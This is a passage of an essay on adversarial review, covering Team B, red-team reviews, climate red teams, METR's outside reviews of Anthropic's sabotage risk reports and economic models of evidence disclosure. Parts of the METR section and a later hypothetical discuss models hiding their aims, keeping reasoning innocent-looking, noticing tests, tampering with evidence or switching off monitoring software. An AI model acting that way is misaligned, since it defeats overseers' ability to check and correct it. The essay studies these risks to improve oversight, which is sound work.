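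Garthoff is less convincing about mirror-imaging. The CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977) upholds that charge, although it complains that the panel had "asserted, not documented" its alternative view. The intelligence agencies' own staff drafted this review in February 1977, and they had little reason to flatter their critics. In the 1960s the agencies had wrongly expected Soviet planners to settle for rough equality, and the reviewers thought that a closer reading of Soviet military writing would have warned the agencies. Garthoff himself supplies another example. In 1960 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to stop at 250 launchers for medium-range and intermediate-range missiles, because Americans thought of Europe and Asia as secondary theatres. The Soviet Union, which had enemies on its borders, built 709.

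So the panel was right that the agencies' method was flawed, but mostly wrong about what correcting it would reveal. The official forecasts also came to overestimate Soviet forces. In every year from 1978 to 1985, even the lowest official projection of Soviet warheads was higher than the true number. In 1972 the agencies had predicted that a new heavy bomber would enter service in 1978, but it arrived in 1988. Garthoff doubts that Team B had much direct effect on these forecasts, and attributes some of the changes to new evidence. He thinks the government needed a more imaginative "Team C" in 1976. Within ten years the Soviet Union had a leader who wanted to end the arms race, and neither team had prepared Ford's successors for that possibility.

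### What the Senate committee found

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated how the two sides had worked and did not try to decide which was right. It supported the idea of outside criticism and thought the two technical panels had shown its value through their constructive contribution and their "mutual give-and-take" with the agencies' analysts.

The committee judged Pipes's panel more harshly. It found that the choice of members had predetermined the result, because they represented only one segment of expert opinion. The panel had also spent much of its time criticising old estimates, although the board and Bush had agreed that it would write alternatives to parts of the new one. Neither side had changed its position much on the broad question of Soviet aims.

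The committee also blamed the agencies for sending relatively junior specialists to debate "prestigious and articulate" opponents. Someone who has spent years studying Soviet air defences can be right about them and still do badly in a debate against a famous professor and several generals. A referee could have reduced this disadvantage by taking the arguments in writing or insisting on one factual point at a time, but the rules didn't provide for one.

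Details of the exercise leaked to the press, and the New York Times ran a story on it on 26 December 1976. The committee rejected as incorrect a press claim that Team B had turned the official estimate "around 180 degrees". The public got a garbled and one-sided account, and the analysts couldn't publish a proper reply because the estimate was secret. The committee couldn't find out who was responsible for the leaks. Pipes certainly wanted the report to be read more widely. On 2 December he had discussed with his colleagues how to get it declassified, and suggested using the Freedom of Information Act. But Wolfowitz was afraid that selective leaks would discredit the team, and nothing in the minutes suggests that any member planned one.

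The Team B exercise shows that Kantrowitz's rule of publishing the result would be hard to follow when the evidence is secret. A hearing on an AI company's unreleased models might face the same problem, because one side could describe the confidential evidence to a reporter and the other might be unable to correct the story without revealing more of that evidence.

The disagreement did lead to a more useful document inside the government. In January 1977 the agencies issued a separate estimate of Soviet objectives that set out two general lines of argument without making each agency choose between them. According to a cover note published by the State Department, the aim was to help the reader understand the argument, not to resolve it. This resembles Scroggin's conflict-clarifying conference, although the agencies kept the result secret.

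### Must challengers be partisans?

Three senators added their own views to the committee's report. Gary Hart, a Democrat, called the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimates gloomier. He pointed out that the agencies could already dissent, and that the Defense Department had more people on the 1976 A Team than the CIA or the State Department had. He thought the exercise had intimidated analysts who held more balanced opinions rather than encouraging dissent. Garthoff's account gives this some support. He found that a few CIA statements about Soviet aims became more cautious, but that little else changed.

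Daniel Patrick Moynihan, also a Democrat, saw nothing odd about the membership. The purpose was to find out why the estimates had been wrong, so he thought it made sense to ask people who had disagreed with them. He wrote that a similar exercise in 1962 might have used analysts who had doubted the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead that had frightened Americans a few years before. Committees like to agree and dislike changing their minds, and he thought a challenger should make this uncomfortable. He also expected people who disliked a panel's findings to call the panel biased, whoever was on it. He suggested that the fair test was which side had better predicted and explained events.

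Malcolm Wallop, a Republican, went further. Dissenting views had long been confined to small footnotes, and he wanted separate teams that each made the best possible case. He also criticised his colleagues for judging the quality of two arguments without asking which was correct. That objection is good in principle, but forecasts such as the number of Backfire bombers in 1984 could not yet be checked in 1978.

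Pipes and five colleagues defended the use of an outside team in recommendations they drafted for the advisory board, which the CIA released with the minutes. They conceded that outside experts would have biases, but argued that they would be free of bureaucratic pressures. They wanted a team with new members perhaps every second year. It would report directly to the president, and nobody could revise its reports. New members would help only if their views differed from those of the old ones, and the proposal didn't require that they did.

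The exercise still has admirers. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Intelligence Report of Team B*, published in 2025, credits it with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat and argues that analysts still make the mistakes Team B identified. The introduction doesn't compare the panel's forecasts with what happened later, and the excerpts that follow leave out the sentence about how the members were chosen.

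Moynihan and Wallop were right that a challenger can be partisan, as Kantrowitz's advocates would have been. But the 1976 exercise had advocates on only one side and no neutral judge. Suppose the official forecast is 300 bombers, the true figure will be 235, and a challenger argues for 500. A reader who splits the difference ends up with 400, which is further from the truth than the official forecast. If a second challenger argued for 150, the reader would have to look at why the two challengers disagreed.

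The committee proposed making outside panels broadly representative. That would prevent another one-sided panel, but Moynihan complained that committees negotiate cautious compromises, and a panel that includes every view might do the same. Two opposed panels would avoid both problems, though they would cost more and take more of the analysts' time.

A government with an official estimate of the danger from AI would have to make a similar choice. Inviting only worried researchers to challenge the estimate would push it up, and inviting only sceptics would push it down. The government couldn't tell from the estimate's past errors which group to invite. The forecasts of Soviet missiles were far too high in 1957 and far too low in 1964, and people who corrected for either error were badly prepared for the next one.

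### Missiles and motives

The panels differed in their members as well as their subjects, so the Senate committee's findings are weak evidence that adversarial procedures work on technical questions and fail on questions about intentions. The committee criticised only Pipes's panel for representing a single point of view, so a mixed panel might have discussed Soviet aims better.

Some evidence suggests that the subject mattered too. The committee found that Pipes's panel had made useful criticisms on certain technical points, even though it made little headway with the agencies on broader issues. The panel had the same members, opinions and opponents in both cases, but did better on the narrower questions.

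A likely reason is that almost any fact about Soviet forces fitted both theories of Soviet intentions. The State Department's analysts thought the Soviets were building shelters as a prudent precaution, while Team B thought the shelters were part of a plan to win a nuclear war. Counting the shelters more carefully wouldn't have settled which theory was right. By contrast, when the subject was a guidance system, both sides could at least say what test result would prove them wrong.

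Five years after the committee praised the technical panels, however, the agencies discovered that Soviet missiles were less accurate than they had come to believe. The accuracy panel had argued well with the analysts but had still leaned toward overestimating accuracy, because neither side had the data. More tests and better analysis eventually corrected the figures, but nothing comparable was available for Soviet intentions. Garthoff sees no evidence that Soviet leaders ever thought they could survive and win a nuclear war, but he accepts that, even with the Cold War over, nobody can fully resolve what they believed.

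## Red-team and blue-team reviews without a judge

In a red-team and blue-team review, the red team looks for what is wrong with the blue team's claim or report. This is a narrower job than Team B's, which wrote a rival estimate. The colours come from Cold War military exercises, in which the red side played the Soviet Union. Usually nobody acts as judge, so the organisers don't have to find the competent but neutral scientists that Kantrowitz needed. A company or government department can hold a review in a few weeks with people it already knows.

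### How a review runs

Suppose engineers believe that a dam will survive any flood they can expect in the next thousand years. As the blue team, they write down this claim and their evidence. The red team replies with a list of objections, such as that the engineers used river records that begin in 1950 and leave out a huge flood in 1911. The engineers answer each objection by correcting the report, supplying more evidence or explaining why the red team is mistaken. The red team notes which answers satisfy it, and the exchange can repeat until neither team has anything new to add. Somebody then decides whether to strengthen the dam.

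That person is often the engineers' boss, who may have promised to keep costs down. A science court would at least have published a finding about the 1911 flood. Without judges, the red team can only make a bad answer look bad, and its chances of doing so depend on choices made before the review starts.

Who appoints the red team can affect what it finds. If a dam is under review, its owner may pick people who are unlikely to cause trouble, while its opponents may pick people who would object to any dam. President Ford's advisory board chose critics who shared its fears about Soviet forces, and they reported that the fears were justified.

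The red team also needs data. If it sees only the report, it can check whether the conclusion follows from the report's evidence, but it won't learn about the 1911 flood unless a member already knows of it. If it can search the owner's archive, it may find what the engineers left out.

A blue team that only has to give a general assurance that it considered every comment can skip the hardest one. Requiring a written reply to each numbered objection makes any omission obvious, and publishing the exchange lets outsiders see it too. However, people may be less frank when they expect the public to read their words, and some evidence has to stay secret.

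### Does the critic have to mean it?

An organisation that can't find a real opponent can assign a colleague to argue against a plan as a devil's advocate.

Management researchers have tested the idea on groups working through invented business cases. Some groups received only an expert's recommendation. Others also received a devil's advocate's criticism of it. A third method, called dialectical inquiry, gave the group a complete counter-plan built on opposite assumptions. Charles Schwenk pooled the laboratory experiments in 1990, and the clearest result was that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than expert advice alone. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, later summed up the research as showing that both techniques led to better decisions than unchallenged advice.

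So an assigned critic is probably better than no critic. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether one is as good as somebody who really disagrees, in an experiment that the magazine Spirituality & Health (2018) describes. Each participant discussed a compensation case with three other people, whose arguments the experimenters had written in advance. On the first ballot the participant learned that two of the others also favoured a low award. In some groups the third agreed. In the rest, the third argued for a high award, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

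The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments, so any difference in their effect had to come from what participants believed about the person making them. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for the view they already held, and the role-play did little to make them consider other angles.

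One possible explanation was that participants didn't know what the devil's advocate really believed. In a second experiment, published in 2001, Nemeth and her colleagues compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants knew that one agreed with the assigned position and that another disagreed with it, but they didn't know the third's view. This time the researchers counted and rated participants' solutions. The sincere dissenter did better than all three advocates, including the one known to believe the assigned argument. Apparently, people take an argument less seriously once they know that somebody has been assigned to make it, even if that person agrees with it.

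In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that a single challenger frees other people from the majority's influence, even if the challenger is wrong. She thinks part of the problem with role-play is that nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending.

These experiments measured how people think during a short discussion, not whether a technical report ends up with fewer mistakes. If a red team finds the missing flood, the finding is just as valid whether or not its members sincerely doubt the dam. Sincerity probably matters more for objections that depend on judgement, which a blue team can easily dismiss, and for how hard the red team is willing to look. Seeking sincere critics also makes the appointment problem worse, because the critics most likely to change people's thinking have strong opinions,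 and the other side will call them biased.

### Rival weapons laboratories

The United States has two laboratories that design nuclear warheads, Los Alamos and Livermore. During the Cold War they competed for the work, each with engineering help from its own branch of a third laboratory, Sandia. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) explains that test explosions then showed whether the designers had been right.

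The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992. The National Academies describe a nuclear test as "in some sense the ultimate 'peer review'", and without tests the weapons laboratories had to rely much more on experts to find problems. Some of these experts work at the laboratory responsible for the weapon and others at its rival. American law also requires each laboratory's director to use "red teams", with members from other laboratories, to challenge the yearly assessment of whether the weapons still work.

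These reviewers are close to ideal. A Livermore physicist reviewing a Los Alamos warhead has the right training, security clearance and access to the data, and works for a rival laboratory, which is a motive to find mistakes. But both laboratories want the warhead to be safe and reliable, so they can discuss the physics without first settling a dispute over values.

The 2015 study concluded that peer review at the laboratories was robust but that design competition was not. In a design competition, each laboratory develops its own warhead for the same purpose, which is closer to dialectical inquiry than to devil's advocacy. In the mid-2000s the two laboratories competed to design a replacement warhead. Livermore won in 2007, but Congress cut off the money before anyone built it. The study called for a new series of competitions, partly to keep the designers' full range of skills in practice.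 This could also help peer review, because people who only criticise others' designs may eventually become worse at it.

The finding that peer review was robust calls for some caution. The agency that runs the laboratories sponsored the study, and the committee could judge only how well the review process worked. Because there have been no tests since 1992, nobody can count the faults that both laboratories missed. Their physicists have read the same literature and learned from the same old test results, so they may well miss some of the same faults.

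### The proposal for a climate red team

In April 2017 the physicist Steven Koonin, a senior Energy Department official under President Obama, proposed in the Wall Street Journal a red-team review of climate science, held entirely in public. A red team would write a critique of an official summary such as the US National Climate Assessment, a blue team would rebut the critique, and the teams would keep exchanging documents until there was little left to add. A commission would moderate the exchange and then hold hearings on what the teams agreed on, what they still disputed and how they might resolve it.

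Koonin thought official summaries made the science look more settled than it was. He expected a traceable record of objections and replies to let outsiders see which conclusions were solid, and he accepted that the exercise might strengthen the consensus.

Scott Pruitt, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), took up the idea and talked about televising the debate. The climate scientists Benjamin Santer and Kerry Emanuel and the historian Naomi Oreskes replied in the Washington Post that science already worked this way, because researchers challenge one another's claims before and after publication. The White House blocked Pruitt's plan around the end of the year.

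The critics had a good point about the existing procedure. The scientists who wrote the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2021 report on the physical science received more than 78,000 review comments and published their replies, a written exchange on a scale that no red team could match. But the scientists had the last word on every comment, and few outsiders will read them all. Koonin's version would have been easier to follow, and it would have had an organised opposition that could challenge poor replies.

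### The Energy Department's five authors

Koonin got a red team of sorts eight years later. In 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, asked him and four others to write a critical review of climate science. The others were John Christy, Judith Curry, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer, all well known for doubting that warming is as dangerous as most climate scientists think. SEJ's *Trump DOE's Climate Skepticism Effort Violated Federal Law, Judge Rules* notes that Wright picked them shortly after the White House had dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next National Climate Assessment. Those scientists were the obvious candidates for a blue team.

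The group's report came out in July 2025. According to S&P Global's *Environmental groups challenge climate study used to justify endangerment finding repeal* (2025), the group concluded that the effects of greenhouse gas emissions are probably less severe than many scientists believe. The day the report came out, the EPA proposed to repeal its "endangerment finding", the 2009 determination that these gases threaten public health and welfare, and cited the group's work in support. The finding was the legal basis for federal limits on vehicle emissions.

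No official blue team was asked to reply to the report, but the Energy Department invited public comments. More than 85 scientists, organised by the climate scientists Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, responded with a review of over 400 pages. They said that the five authors had selected convenient evidence and misrepresented studies. Zeke Hausfather, whose 2019 paper had found that old climate models predicted temperatures well, complained that the report ignored this finding and used a single figure from the paper's supplementary material to cast doubt on the models. That September, the National Academies published a study which concluded that the EPA's 2009 finding had been accurate and that the evidence had since become stronger.

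An outsider could learn a lot from reading the two documents side by side, and could easily check a claim such as Hausfather's by opening his paper. But the exchange lacked most of what Koonin had proposed in 2017. It had no commission, no hearings and no second round, because the department disbanded the group within days of the scientists' reply. The EPA had also proposed its new policy before the scientists could answer the critique, so their reply could not inform the proposal.

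### What the lawsuit decided

Two advocacy organisations, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued in August 2025 under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which, according to S&P Global, requires government committees to include balanced viewpoints and hold public meetings. According to TribLive, the Energy Department argued that the law didn't apply because it had assembled the group only "to exchange facts or information with a Federal official". It also argued that the case became moot once the group no longer existed.

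In September Judge William Young ruled that the law did apply but refused an injunction because he saw no irreparable injury, according to Mealey's *Mass. Federal Judge Rules 'Secret' Climate Change Resistance Group Subject To FACA* (2025). The government later stopped contesting the violation, and E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group* reports that Young gave it two weeks to hand over the group's records. The records indicated that the group had met in secret at least 18 times.

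Young entered his judgment on 30 January 2026. The Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* lists its terms. He declared that the law covered the group, but was satisfied that the government had made up for the secrecy by disclosing the records. He dismissed the EPA from the case because he saw no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had broken the law.

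The plaintiffs therefore won a declaration and obtained many emails, months after the report had served its purpose. The case was about how the department had formed and run the group, so it did not resolve the scientific dispute. In February the EPA repealed the endangerment finding, relying mainly on its reading of the Clean Air Act.

The lawsuit also shows a legal difficulty for any American agency that wants a red team, because the law requires balance and a red team is deliberately one-sided. An agency would probably face less legal risk if it appointed both teams together and let the public watch, as Koonin originally suggested.

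### The charge of false balance

Many scientists object that climate red teams, even in their fairest form, create false balance. If five people sit on each side of a table, viewers may conclude that experts are evenly split when nearly all of them agree.

In experiments published in 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler told participants how many experts took each side of a question, and also showed some of them a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at telling questions on which experts largely agreed from questions on which they were divided, even though they had the numbers too. So an organiser can't fully prevent this confusion by announcing at the start that 97 experts out of 100 support the blue team.

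Supporters of red teams reply that the number of experts on each side doesn't show who is right. The majority may have copied one another's assumptions, as American intelligence analysts did in the 1960s when they underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. That is a good reason to examine the minority's arguments, but a weaker reason to do so on television, where the audience will remember that there were two sides and forget most of what they said. A written exchange, with replies attached to each objection, does less to make a weak argument look credible.

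The objection also depends on there being a large, well-supported majority. Climate scientists have measured warming for decades and tested its causes in many independent ways. AI researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe run from almost nothing to near certainty, and neither extreme has a comparable record of successful predictions. Two equal teams would therefore misrepresent AI research less than they would climate science. They could still mislead people about narrower questions where the evidence is fairly one-sided, such as whether current AI agents sometimes cheat on tasks.

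### Outside reviews of AI companies' risk reports

Some AI companies now write documents that a red team can attack. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own. The company asked METR, which had tested how AI affects programmers' speed, to criticise an unredacted draft.

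METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a process that lasted from August to October. METR saw unpublished material, including an internal critique by another Anthropic team. It sent Anthropic a list of assumptions that the safety argument depended on and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. METR then wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check that their accounts matched. Anthropic called for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That interview turned up no substantial inconsistency, which is only slightly reassuring.

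The most useful discovery was that training may have put more than negligible pressure on the model to keep its written reasoning looking innocent. The models write out reasoning before they act, and Anthropic, as the blue team, had treated the absence of bad intentions in this reasoning as evidence of safety. Such pressure would weaken that evidence. Anthropic at first gave a one-line answer that any pressure was negligible. When METR, an outside reviewer, asked for more detail, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

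METR graded its objections as minor, significant or critical, where critical ones were serious enough to threaten the main conclusion. An earlier version of its review had 17 minor objections and 6 significant ones. The published version had 9 and 3, although a few of these were new. METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic was too confident about detecting a model that hid its aims or noticed when people were testing it.

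The next review, of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, left a better record of what changed. METR asked more than two dozen questions and sent Anthropic a draft on 25 February 2026, and Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. METR then published one review of the original report and another of the revision. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists the objections that the revision resolved, two significant and six minor. This lets readers see what the red team achieved, which they could not do from the final version alone.

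### How "none" became fifteen

The same disagreement about Opus 4.6 came up in two reviews. Anthropic wanted to show that the model couldn't yet do its researchers' work. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

METR pointed out that five of the sixteen had at first given a more worrying answer. Anthropic had gone back to only those five to clarify what they meant. It told METR that the five had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR objected that employees may feel some pressure when their company questions an answer it didn't want, though METR saw no sign that this had happened.

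The second review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), went further. The least worrying answer on the form was "unlikely", which covered any probability below 50%, so even an answer from an employee who put the chance at 45% would have counted as reassuring. Anthropic also disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question in the follow-up. METR wrote that an accurate summary would be that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one didn't answer, and it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

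METR found the report's evidence inadequate but agreed with its conclusion, because Opus 4.6 had been publicly available for months and nobody had credibly reported that it was automating a dangerous field of research. That reasoning is sensible for a model already in use, but it would not have helped an official decide whether to allow the release, before anyone had months of experience with the model.

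### Who controls the red team

Under its policy of July 2026, Anthropic chooses its own reviewers, but it must consult its board and get the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. Reviewers can't have a financial stake in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there, and the company looks for people with reasons to be candid. It asks them to comment within 30 days. The chief executive and a designated safety official then decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. The blue team's leaders therefore choose the red team, subject to the Trust's approval, and decide what to do about its objections.

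For the reviews in the first half of 2026, Anthropic could also veto publication. METR disclosed this and said it wanted to move to an arrangement in which the company could only remove confidential details. The veto still applied to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a brief review based entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic removed nothing from the review. But readers can't see reviews that a company may have vetoed, and a reviewer who knows about the veto may soften a sentence without being asked.

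In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a much deeper investigation into how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR said it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that publishing it could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In 2025 it had judged Anthropic's redactions small and reasonable. By late 2026 METR, as the red team, was seeing far more evidence than before, but the public had to take more of its conclusions on trust.

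The deeper access exposed a difference between the public and private reports that no outsider could have noticed. Anthropic's public report in August had described a significant speed-up that was less than double. The private version put the central estimate only just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

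The wording mattered because Anthropic uses thresholds to decide when a model requires more caution. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Because there was no judge to rule on that question, both positions stand and the company decides for itself how to act.

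Anthropic also had one of its own models review its August report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code for the review. A model can read far more of a company's files than a small team of outsiders could in 30 days, and may well find errors. But its findings are weak evidence on whether models like itself hide their intentions, which the report also had to address. Anthropic warns in its own policy that once AI systems do much of the work behind a risk assessment, analysts should consider whether those systems have tampered with the evidence.

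For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a voluntary pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside their own organisations. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. But Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, and METR's November review shows how easily a company and its critics can disagree about such a judgement. The trust can also request a review at any time, so the company's managers aren't the only people who can start one.

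## What a judge can learn from opposed advocates: models and experiments

METR's reviewers depended on Anthropic for most of what they knew about its models. Anyone who judges a technical dispute similarly relies on people who know more and often want a particular answer. Economists have worked out mathematically when such a judge can still learn the truth. Psychologists have run mock hearings with volunteers, and computer scientists have had AI models argue in front of less informed judges.

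### What silence tells the judge

People believed that opposed interests bring out the facts long before anyone tested the idea. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examined it with a mathematical model in which the parties know the relevant facts and can prove them. The parties can withhold evidence but can't forge it.

Under these assumptions, the judge may not need two sides. Suppose an AI company has tested how often its model obeys dangerous requests. The rate is a whole number from 1% to 10%, and the company wants the judge to think it is low. A company at 1% publishes the result. A judge who hears nothing can therefore rule out 1%, so a company at 2% looks worse by staying silent than by publishing. It publishes too, and the same reasoning applies at 3%, 4% and so on. Only a company at 10% gains nothing by publishing, so the judge can treat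 silence as an admission of 10%.

For this to work, the judge has to be suspicious and to know that the company ran the test, what the results might have been and what the company wants. If a trusting judge takes silence to mean an average result, every company with a worse result benefits from saying nothing. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between parties doesn't generally make up for a judge's lack of sophistication or information, but that it does help if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) summarise the point in *Competition in Persuasion*: all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants the judge to know it.

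Opponents in a dispute over AI won't always meet that condition. If a company and its critics both rely on the same badly designed test, for example, neither gains by pointing out the flaw.

### When the facts are hard to find

The parties may also not know all the facts. Suppose that a fact showing danger, such as a record of a model secretly switching off the software that monitors it, exists with probability 0.5. If the fact exists, the worried side finds it with probability 0.8 and always shows it to the judge.

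Out of 100 such disputes, the fact exists in 50, and the worried side produces it in 40 of those. In the other 60, the worried side produces nothing, but the fact still exists in 10. A judge who is shown nothing should therefore put the probability that the fact exists at 10/60, or about 17%.

Now suppose the worried side finds such facts with a probability of only 0.2. It produces the fact in 10 disputes out of 100 and nothing in the other 90. The fact exists in 40 of those 90, so the judge learns almost nothing from the side's silence, which lowers the probability only from 50% to 40/90, or about 44%.

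In general, if the fact exists with probability *p* and the worried side finds it with probability *q*, the probability after silence is *p*(1 − *q*)/(1 − *pq*). With *p* at 0.5, this gives:

| Chance of finding the fact if it exists | Probability that it exists, after silence |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 44% |
| 0 | 50% |

A judge who doesn't know which row applies might assume that the critics searched well when they had hardly any access, and would then regard a nearly even question as almost settled.

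AI companies hold much of the relevant evidence, including internal test results, training records and incident reports, so an outside critic is often near the bottom of the table. A company that says its critics have produced no evidence may be right, but the judge should ask how likely the critics were to find any.

One remedy is to give the critics more access, which moves the dispute to a higher row of the table. Another is for the judge to ask the company for its complete test records and draw conclusions if it refuses. Suppose the company would hand over clean records with probability 0.9 and would never hand over records that contained the dangerous fact. A refusal then raises the probability that the fact exists from 50% to 0.5/0.55, or about 91%.

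Trade secrets weaken this inference. If the company would release even clean records only half the time, because rivals could learn from them, the probability that a refusal hides damaging records is only 0.5/0.75, or about 67%. So every honest company that keeps its records secret makes it easier for a dishonest one to do the same. A company can also skip a test whose result it might not like, which leaves no record to hide, so the judge would have to require the test as well as the results.

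Rivalry between companies doesn't necessarily help either. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe two drug companies whose products each have a 20% chance of working well for a given customer. Half the customers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if they think a drug is more likely than not to work. Each company can either tell customers whether its own drug will work for them or say nothing.

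If both companies say nothing, each sells to 25% of customers. If both tell the truth, some cautious customers start buying, and each sells to 34%. But if only one tells the truth, most of its customers learn that its drug won't work for them, so it sells to 20% while its silent rival sells to 40%. Each company therefore does better by saying nothing, whatever the other does. If each could also reveal how well the other's drug worked, both would do so, and the result would be different.

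AI companies can test one another's released models, but not the ones they keep for internal use, which may be the most dangerous. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove more generally that competition is guaranteed not to reduce the information revealed, whatever the parties want, only if any one party could reveal as much by itself as all of them could together. A critic with full access to a company's models and records would come close to meeting that condition, but a critic who can read only what the company publishes would not.

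### Why two advocates may search harder than one investigator

So far we have treated the chance of finding a fact as fixed, but it depends partly on how hard people look. Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) studies how to pay people to look when nobody can observe their effort and their pay can depend only on the final decision.

An official who can tighten the rules on AI, loosen them or leave them alone might hire one neutral investigator to search for evidence of both danger and safety. If the investigator works hard and finds strong evidence of both, the two cancel out and the rules stay as they are. But the rules also stay as they are if the investigator does nothing and finds nothing. A bonus for leaving the rules alone would therefore reward laziness, and a bonus for changing them would tempt an investigator who found both kinds of evidence to hide one.

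Instead of hiring a neutral investigator, the official can hire two advocates and pay one if the rules become tighter and the other if they become looser. Each then has a reason to search for evidence that supports their side. In the model, the two advocates either produce more information than the neutral investigator or cost less.

The argument relies heavily on the rule about pay. An official who can inspect an investigator's notes, or ask another laboratory to repeat some of the work, can reward thoroughness directly. Many scientists would also search hard out of curiosity or to protect their reputations. The model fits hired consultants better than researchers who already argue about AI unpaid in their spare time.

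In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) model an adviser who wants the same outcome as the decision-maker but starts with a different opinion about the facts. Worried and sceptical AI experts are often in this position, since both want to avoid a catastrophe but disagree about how likely one is. Che and Kartik find that an adviser whose opinion differs more from the decision-maker's has more reason to gather evidence, partly to persuade the decision-maker and partly because the decision-maker will be suspicious if the adviser presents none. But an adviser who disagrees more also reveals less of the evidence they find.

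Other models compare adversarial and inquisitorial hearings directly. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin finds that an arbitrator does better by listening to opposed parties than by investigating alone, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are. Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that the set-up favours this result because the two parties get two independent chances to learn the truth, while the investigator gets one. A government could reduce that advantage by appointing two investigators.

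Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, find that neither procedure always does better. In their model, the parties have better information than the inquisitor, but each produces only its most favourable evidence, while the inquisitor averages a neutral sample. Suppose nine tests of an AI system find failure rates of 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 18%, which average 4%. If the sceptics report the 1% and the worried side reports the 18%, a judge who splits the difference arrives at 9.5%. But the advocates do better if the inquisitor would have run only two tests and missed the 18% result, which matters most.

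### Law students buying facts

In the early 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began testing such claims on volunteers. *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) describes an experiment in which 104 first-year law students acted as lawyers in an invented criminal case. Two friends had quarrelled in a tavern. One knocked the other down, and the man on the floor stabbed him with a piece of glass. The issue was whether the stabbing was self-defence.

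The students had five opportunities to buy facts about the case. They paid in points, each new fact cost more than the last, and they believed that leftover points would earn them money. The experimenters told half of them to win for a client, and these students would earn more if they did. They told the rest to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The experimenters also controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student bought were favourable to that student's side.

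The partisan lawyers bought significantly more facts than the neutral lawyers only when the evidence was going against them. When 25% of the facts were favourable, partisans bought an average of 24.5 or 27.5 facts, depending on whether they thought their opponent was neutral or partisan. The neutral lawyers bought 19 or 21.5.

The partisans were also very selective about which facts they passed on. On an index from 0 (a representative selection of facts) to 1 (the greatest possible bias), partisans scored between 0.81 and 0.97, while no group of neutral lawyers scored above 0.15. Partisans were slightly less biased when they faced another partisan. Diamond and Zeisel, in *Book Review*, suggest that these partisans expected their opponent to bring up the damaging facts anyway and preferred to mention them first, as defence lawyers often do with a client's criminal record.

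In a contest between partisans, the lawyer with the weaker case bought 27.5 facts on average, of which about 7 helped that side. The lawyer with the stronger case bought 17, of which about 13 helped. If each had passed on only the helpful facts, the judge would have seen roughly 20 facts, with 35% favouring the weaker side, when the true proportion was 25%. The weaker side's extra searching makes a lopsided case look closer than it is, even when both lawyers tell the truth. This is the false balance that climate scientists complained about.

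Diamond and Zeisel doubt that real lawyers would behave like the students. A busy lawyer with a weak case may settle it and spend the time on a stronger one, whereas each student had only one case. This objection is weaker for AI, where committed experts on both sides have pursued the same dispute for years.

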